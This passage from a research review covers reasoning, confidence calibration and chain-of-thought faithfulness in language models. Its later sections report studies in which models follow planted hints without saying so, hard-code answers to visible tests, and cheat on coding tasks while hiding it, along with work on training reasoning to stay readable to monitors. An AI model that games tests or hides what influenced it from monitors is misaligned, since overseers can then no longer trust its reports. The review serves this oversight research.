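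As accuracy rose, the probability the model gave its answer became almost useless for finding mistakes. Reasoning raised that probability for both right and wrong answers. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length didn't cause the increase.

To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues masked each mention of the predicted answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability. On a dataset of general questions about images, the ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for the model without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The final answers were the same in all three reasoning conditions, so changes in accuracy can't explain the recovery.

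### Why the findings disagree

| Study | Confidence measured by | What varied | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Stated range | Type of model, point in the reasoning | Better calibration |
| Podolak and Verma | Stated percentage | Number of reasoning tokens | Better ranking, errors still overconfident |
| Mei and colleagues | Stated percentage | Reasoning effort | More overconfidence |
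| Hiremath and Hiremath | Stated number | Instructions about reasoning | Smaller gap, still large |
| Welch and colleagues | Answer probability | Reasoning or none | Higher confidence, worse ranking |

Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues both used stated confidence, so the type of measure can't explain their disagreement. But Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, and early points in the reasoning with later ones, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of effort in models that were already reasoning. Calibration may improve at first and then level off or get worse with more reasoning, which would also fit the lack of benefit from adding "Wait".

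The result from Welch and colleagues probably has more to do with how confidence was measured. An answer's token probability shows how predictable the answer is from the preceding text. When asked for a confidence rating, the model makes a new judgement, which can take account of doubts and rejected alternatives in that text. But asking isn't always better. When Welch and colleagues also had the model judge whether its answer was correct, prompted reasoning raised the ranking score of this judgement from 0.47 to 0.56 on visual maths but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.31 on identifying pet breeds. Written reasoning may be less helpful when the doubt is about what the image shows.

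None of these experiments varied the model, the signal and the amount of reasoning together, so the size of each effect is still unclear.

### Consequences for controlling confidence

The two-stage formula shows why confidence after reasoning needs careful interpretation. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

P(A | Q) = average of P(A | Q, R) over possible R

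Suppose 60% of a model's attempts lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and each attempt ends with 99% confidence in its own conclusion. A single attempt has an entropy of 0.06 nats, while the mixture over attempts has an entropy of 0.67. The difference comes from following one line of reasoning, without any new evidence about the question. The final probability alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a justified increase in confidence, such as when a calculation settles a question that the model couldn't answer immediately.

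Controlling entropy at the final answer may therefore be too late. As in the first section's four-option example, a minimum entropy would sometimes make the sampler choose an answer that contradicts the model's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion was right. A method for keeping alternatives open would have to act before the model settles on an answer, and the results from Scalena and colleagues suggest that this point varies widely between models. This problem affects confidence rewards less, because they compare the model's stated confidence with the outcome and can train the model to discount its own certainty.

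DeepConf selects among whole responses by sampling many chains of reasoning and filtering them by token confidence. According to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), much of what this kind of filter detects is the length of the chain. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, models reasoned more briefly when their prior beliefs were stronger, so a filter that favours short chains might also favour answers the model preferred from the start.

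Agreement between independent samples is usually a safer signal, although it takes more compute. In the example above, it would recover the 60–40 split that a single attempt hides. But it isn't reliable everywhere. When Welch and colleagues prompted the model to reason about pet breeds, the ranking score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Sampling also can't reveal a mistake that a strong prior belief causes in every attempt.

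## Whether controlling confidence keeps written reasoning faithful

A model can report its confidence accurately and still write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. To test whether controlling confidence makes reasoning more faithful, a researcher would compare equally accurate versions of one model that differ only in the control, such as the temperature, an entropy bonus or a calibration reward. The researcher would then edit the prompt or the reasoning and check whether the answers and explanations change as they should. No study seems to have met all these conditions, though several come close.

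### Why accuracy has to stay fixed

In Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts judged more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. They called a chain unfaithful if it rationalised an answer the model had already settled on, or if its steps had no real connection to the question or the answer. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, split the labelled chains by whether the answer was right:

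| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Suppose a confidence control raises accuracy from 50% to 70% and leaves both of these rates unchanged. The overall share of unfaithful chains then falls from 29% to 23%, and the method appears to have improved the reasoning even though it only produced more right answers.

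Some of the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness comes from how unfaithfulness was defined. Disconnected reasoning made up 58% of the unfaithful cases, and a chain with gaps in its logic is more likely to end in a wrong answer. The experts also couldn't see inside the models, so they judged faithfulness from the text alone.

### Changing only the temperature

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of faithfulness across temperatures. It tests whether a model systematically argues for contradictory answers when asked, for example, whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. For GPT-4o mini, 13.1% of question pairs were unfaithful at temperature 0.3 and 13.7% at 0.7, each with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The same types of question led to unfaithful reasoning at 0.7 and 1.0.

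This is evidence that temperature alone does little, but it covers only one model, and the test changes the question rather than the reasoning. The result is unsurprising because temperature doesn't change the order of the logits, so a strong bias in the network will remain. Training changes the network and might have a larger effect.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6 reduced agreement between the model's samples from 66% to 30%, a large drop in internal confidence, while accuracy stayed near 37%. But they tested the model's reasoning only at temperature 1, so the study doesn't show whether changing confidence this way affects how faithful the reasoning is.

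*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.6 on 60 problems per setting. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20% more reasoning at the higher temperature, and its accuracy on maths fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. The comparison covers accuracy, length and consistency, so it doesn't show whether faithfulness changed.

### Scores that move with entropy

A fair test also needs a faithfulness score that doesn't change just because the model becomes more confident. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, show that this is hard to find. They ask whether information about the answer travels from the prompt through the reasoning, or takes a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. Faithful reasoning has to meet three requirements:

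- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning alone is enough to predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds little.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

One way to score the completeness of written reasoning is to stop the answer tokens from attending to the prompt and measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer distributions with and without this block. A large divergence suggests that the model took a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, bypassing the written reasoning. But on a model trained to repair code, the score depended strongly, though not monotonically, on the entropy of the answer, so it was partly measuring how sure the model was.

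A companion score for necessity is measured by blocking the model's written reasoning. When a hint changed the answer to a science question, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The necessity score failed this basic check because it ranked the distilled model as more faithful.

A hypothetical example with two possible answers shows how confidence affects such scores. Removing some text lowers the chosen answer's lead by 2 logits in both an unsure model and a confident one. The lead falls from 1 to −1 in the unsure model, which changes its answer, and from 5 to 3 in the confident model, which does not.

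| Measure | Unsure model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, before and after | 73% and 27% | 99.3% and 95.3% |
| Change in probability | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Change in log probability | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.46 | 0.03 |

The text has the same effect on the logits in both models, but the scores differ by a factor of 11 to 24. All three scores are in use. One score in FaithCoT-Bench averages the change in probability when each reasoning step is removed. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a step, lets the model continue from there, and records the drop in the original answer's log probability.

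A method that lowers entropy can therefore score as more faithful on one measure, because the shortcut from the prompt looks weaker, and less faithful on another, because the reasoning looks less necessary. If dependence on the reasoning is defined by how often removing it would change the answer, a confident model does depend on it less. That definition is reasonable, but it makes confidence part of what is being measured, so a correlation between confidence and faithfulness is much less informative.

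Jia and colleagues prefer a score based on gradients. They measure how sensitive the answer's loss is to each token, then compute how much of the total sensitivity comes from the prompt and how much from the reasoning. When there are two possible answers, higher confidence shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so these shares don't change. The scores varied more smoothly with entropy and ranked the two models correctly. However, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which may differ from the effect of deleting a whole step.

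The sufficiency score has a different weakness. It is the entropy of the answer according to an outside model that is given only the reasoning. Reasoning that states the answer early will score well, even if the original model chose the answer first and then wrote the reasoning to justify it.

### Two regimes of unfaithfulness

Angdembay and colleagues checked several automatic scores against the human labels. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a score rates an unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a faithful one. Among chains with right answers, the three best algorithmic scores reached 0.63 to 0.67. Among chains with wrong answers, which include 69% of the unfaithful chains, no algorithmic score was detectably better than guessing. GPT-4o mini, prompted to judge the chains, reached 0.83 on those with right answers and 0.68 on those with wrong ones.

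Among right answers, the step-removal score averaged 0.23 for faithful chains and 0.41 for unfaithful ones, even though a higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain. This is probably because a model that has really solved a problem can recover from a missing step, whereas an invented justification is closely tied to its answer. High confidence could also lower the score by keeping the change in probability small. A training method that made a model more capable could therefore lower the score without making its explanations worse.

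There is also no reference measure to settle such disagreements. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats all current faithfulness scores as proxies and argues for using several. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) notes that editing the text tests only whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Testing whether the reasoning reflects what the model has stored in its parameters requires changing those parameters.

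### A graph of which steps support which

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare what a model relies on with what its text presents as support:

1. Divide the response into steps. For each step, and for the answer, another language model lists a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows. These links form a graph.
2. Measure how the tested model predicts each step from the problem alone, from the problem and the supporting steps, and from everything written so far.
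3. Count the change that the supporting steps bring as supported dependence, and the further change from the rest of the text as unsupported. Unfaithfulness is the unsupported share of the total.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives its final choice a probability of 20% when it sees only the problem, 80% when it also sees the supporting steps, and 90% when it sees the full text. The divergence is 0.83 for the first change and 0.04 for the second, so about 4% of the dependence is unsupported.

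To check the score, Liu and colleagues gave models extra information and told them not to mention it. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model working on competition maths was given an answer supposedly endorsed by an expert, unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% at the answer but didn't rise over the whole chain. Giving an outline of the intermediate goals raised the whole-chain score from 17.7% to 18.9% on the maths, and from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that combine several facts. The score therefore rises roughly where the hidden information should affect the reasoning, though some of the changes are small.

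Across five models and three datasets, unfaithfulness at the answer had a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.80 with the answer's entropy. The correlation was 0.48 to 0.88 for the unsupported part alone. There was no clear link over the whole chain, where the correlations for the 30-billion-parameter model were 0.04 to 0.15.

These correlations don't show that making a model more confident would make its answers more faithful. Low confidence may lead a model to draw on material outside the stated support, but a hard question could also cause both the low confidence and the reliance on that material. The measurement problem also applies here, because the unsupported part is a divergence between two predictions, and the same influence on the logits can produce a much larger divergence when the model is unsure.

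The link was also weaker, and sometimes reversed, for steps further from the answer. So even if the link at the answer were causal, lowering average entropy over the whole response would be a poor way to use it.

Unlike the human labels, the graph-based score had no consistent relationship with correctness. For the largest model, wrong answers were slightly more faithful than right ones on maths, but less faithful on questions that combine facts. The different definitions of faithfulness are enough to explain this. Human annotators count a broken argument as unfaithful, while the graph-based score measures whether the model depends on the steps it cites, and a model can depend on them entirely even when they are wrong.

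### Lower entropy during reinforcement learning

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two small reasoning models during reinforcement learning that rewarded correctness and format. They planted hints that pointed to wrong answers, then used another model as a monitor to judge whether the reasoning showed that the hint had influenced the answer. Their monitorability score is high when the monitor detects real influence and raises few false alarms.

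Checkpoints with lower entropy usually scored higher on monitorability. The correlation reached −0.82 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Xiong and colleagues describe entropy reduction as a driver of monitorability, but they didn't vary entropy independently. As entropy falls during training, the model's knowledge, habits and use of the prompt also change. Accuracy varied between checkpoints as well, though its correlation with monitorability was weak and inconsistent.

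The training data also affected the scores. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.63 when the training mixture included instruction-following exercises and 0.54 when it didn't. The smaller model averaged 0.21 when trained on hard maths problems and 0.39 when trained on easy ones.

Random variation can also produce part of the correlation. The score covers only problems where the hinted answer appears more often with the hint than without it. Suppose a hint has no effect, the reasoning never mentions it, and researchers take four samples with the hint and four without. If a model chooses the hinted option 25% of the time, 34% of such problems still pass this filter by chance. If a more confident model chooses it 2% of the time, only 7% pass. Each of these problems scores zero even though the hint had no effect, so they lower the less confident model's average more. Xiong and colleagues dropped test sets where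 hints had almost no overall effect, but the remaining sets can still contain individual problems of this kind.

Xiong and colleagues also found that in the more monitorable checkpoints, the answer tokens attended less to the reasoning and more to the prompt. Attention is weak evidence of influence, but one would expect the opposite if the answer had come to depend more on the reasoning, and they warn of a "false sense of monitorability". In a separate test, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer followed. The results agreed closely with the hint score for Qwen3-4B and less closely for the smaller model. Changing the conclusion is the better intervention, but they report the correlation with entropy only for the hint score, so this test hasn't been connected to confidence.

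Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths with a small entropy bonus and Clip-Higher, a raised clipping limit that helps prevent entropy collapse. When they later planted wrong hints, the share of hint-following responses that acknowledged the hint kept falling as training went on. These two controls were not enough to keep the reasoning open about what had influenced it. There was no matching run without them, so we can't tell whether they slowed the decline or contributed to it.

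### Rewards for stable and calibrated reasoning

Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, tried to improve faithfulness through confidence directly. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with a reward for the required format and two further terms:

- **Confidence:** (2o − 1)(2q − 1), where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence.
- **Entropy spikes:** −max(0, z − 1.5), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the highest token entropy exceeds the response's average.

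Average entropy in the reasoning fell from 0.431 to 0.405, or about 6%. On 100 maths problems, accuracy rose from 34% to 37% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.19. None of these results measures whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that the answer depended on it. The evidence for better reasoning is a single integration problem, on which the trained model is described as keeping to a consistent method. Consistent steps make an explanation more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

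The other results also need caution. Like PPO-C's adjustment, the confidence term is linear in the stated confidence, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. The share of correctly formatted responses rose from 52% to 96%, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from answers that the checker couldn't parse before. The paper reports that gain as statistically significant, but a net change of three problems in 100 can't be, because even if training had fixed three problems and broken none, a two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.25. The base model's reported ECE of 0.42 is also larger than its reported average gap between confidence and correctness of 0.38, which is impossible if both cover the same answers.

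Penalising entropy spikes could even make written reasoning less faithful. A model might learn to avoid words such as "wait", which Wu and colleagues often found at high-entropy positions. Its reasoning would then look smoother only because it no longer showed the model's uncertainty.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. After training, the model's confidence rose more from the first statement to the second on questions it got right than on those it got wrong. The paper concludes that the model uses its reasoning and answer to update its confidence. That is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out that the model responds to the answer alone. Changing the reasoning while keeping the answer fixed would help test this.

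### Forecasts that change while the text stays the same

Sarfati and colleagues studied a forecasting model that reads news articles, writes its reasoning and states a probability for its answer. They removed one article at a time and compared the change in the probability with the change in the reasoning. The rank correlation was only 0.22. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary samples.

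Some of those 107 shifts may be noise, because each probability is an average of three responses. If single responses vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, two such averages will differ by more than 5 points about 22% of the time, even when the article had no effect. The count could also miss unfaithful cases, because a change in wording doesn't show that the reasoning described the article's influence correctly.

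The model cited the evidence it relied on much more often when that evidence was misleading. When the researchers inserted a fabricated article, 81.2% of the forecasts adopted its claim and cited the article, and only 2.5% adopted the claim without mentioning the article. A test that plants striking false evidence could therefore make a model look more faithful than a test that removes ordinary evidence.

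Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from hidden states whether a forecast would turn out right. Its ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Since the AUROCs were almost equal (0.756 and 0.758), recalibrating the stated numbers might have worked about as well. The probe is more interesting for detecting influence that the text leaves out. In the 107 silent cases, its estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

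Across all cases, changes in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast. The paper compares this with the 0.22 for the text, but only the 0.57 figure includes the fabricated articles. The probe also shows only that the hidden states carry information about the shift, not that the model used that information to produce the shift.

These results matter for confidence rewards because a stated probability can change with evidence that the reasoning never mentions. A reward that compares the probability with the outcome would improve calibration without correcting the omission. The researchers also trained a maths model with DCPO, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately, but they used it to compare calibration and ran their faithfulness tests on the forecaster.

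### Training for faithfulness directly

Instead of hoping that better confidence will improve the reasoning, developers can train for faithfulness itself. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions with an objective that combines two terms:

(1 − α) × log probability given all earlier text + α × log probability given only the supporting steps

The second term rewards the model when each step is predictable from the steps that support it. Before training, a joint version also deletes steps that don't lead to the answer.

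| Training | Unfaithfulness, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Unfaithfulness, Omni-MATH-2 | Accuracy, Omni-MATH-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 75.7% | 22.1% | 34.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8% | 78.2% | 22.1% | 35.9% |
| Faithfulness objective | 19.7% | 78.5% | 21.8% | 35.9% |
| Joint version | 18.3% | 78.8% | 20.9% | 35.9% |

Accuracy didn't fall, but the faithfulness objective alone improved the score it targeted by less than half a standard error. The joint version improved that score more, mostly by removing reasoning steps. On MATH, even the joint version was less faithful than the model before fine-tuning, because ordinary training on correct solutions had worsened the score.

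Jia and colleagues changed how reinforcement learning updates the network. Their most successful method, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates, without changing the sampled responses or rewards. On maths problems without hints, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training throughout. Models trained either way followed wrong hints about equally often, but the share of hint-following responses that explicitly acknowledged the hint stayed stable under CoT Gradient and fell under ordinary training.

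This experiment is nearly the one needed to test whether controlling confidence keeps reasoning faithful. It changes one part of training, accuracy stays level, and planted hints test the explanation. Repeating it with an entropy target or a calibration reward in place of the gradient change would show whether confidence control has a similar effect. More open reasoning doesn't mean better behaviour, though, as models in a code-repair task still learned to hard-code the answers to visible tests. The new methods mainly made this easier to see.

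In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output. For each prompt, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output. The reward is the log probability of an output after its own reasoning, minus the log of its average probability across all the sampled reasoning, with the difference divided by the output's length. If an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.3 on average, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing what a given piece of reasoning leads to, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code.

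The test used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, with false alarms in 3.9% of honest cases. When the model was instead rewarded for longer reasoning, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, so length explains little of the gain. The new training also changed how often the model solved problems properly, so that behaviour wasn't held fixed.

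The quantity behind this reward shows more precisely why entropy matters. It equals the entropy of the output before reasoning minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. In the previous section's example of a 60–40 split, the reasoning carries about 0.6 nats of information about the answer. If training has collapsed the split to 99–1, the reasoning can carry at most 0.06 nats, however long it is. Raising entropy helps only if the reasoning then resolves the extra uncertainty. A single entropy band for the whole response can't distinguish these cases, because it ignores when the model becomes sure. Even reasoning that identifies the answer perfectly may be unfaithful if the model settled on that answer in its first few words and spent the rest justifying it.
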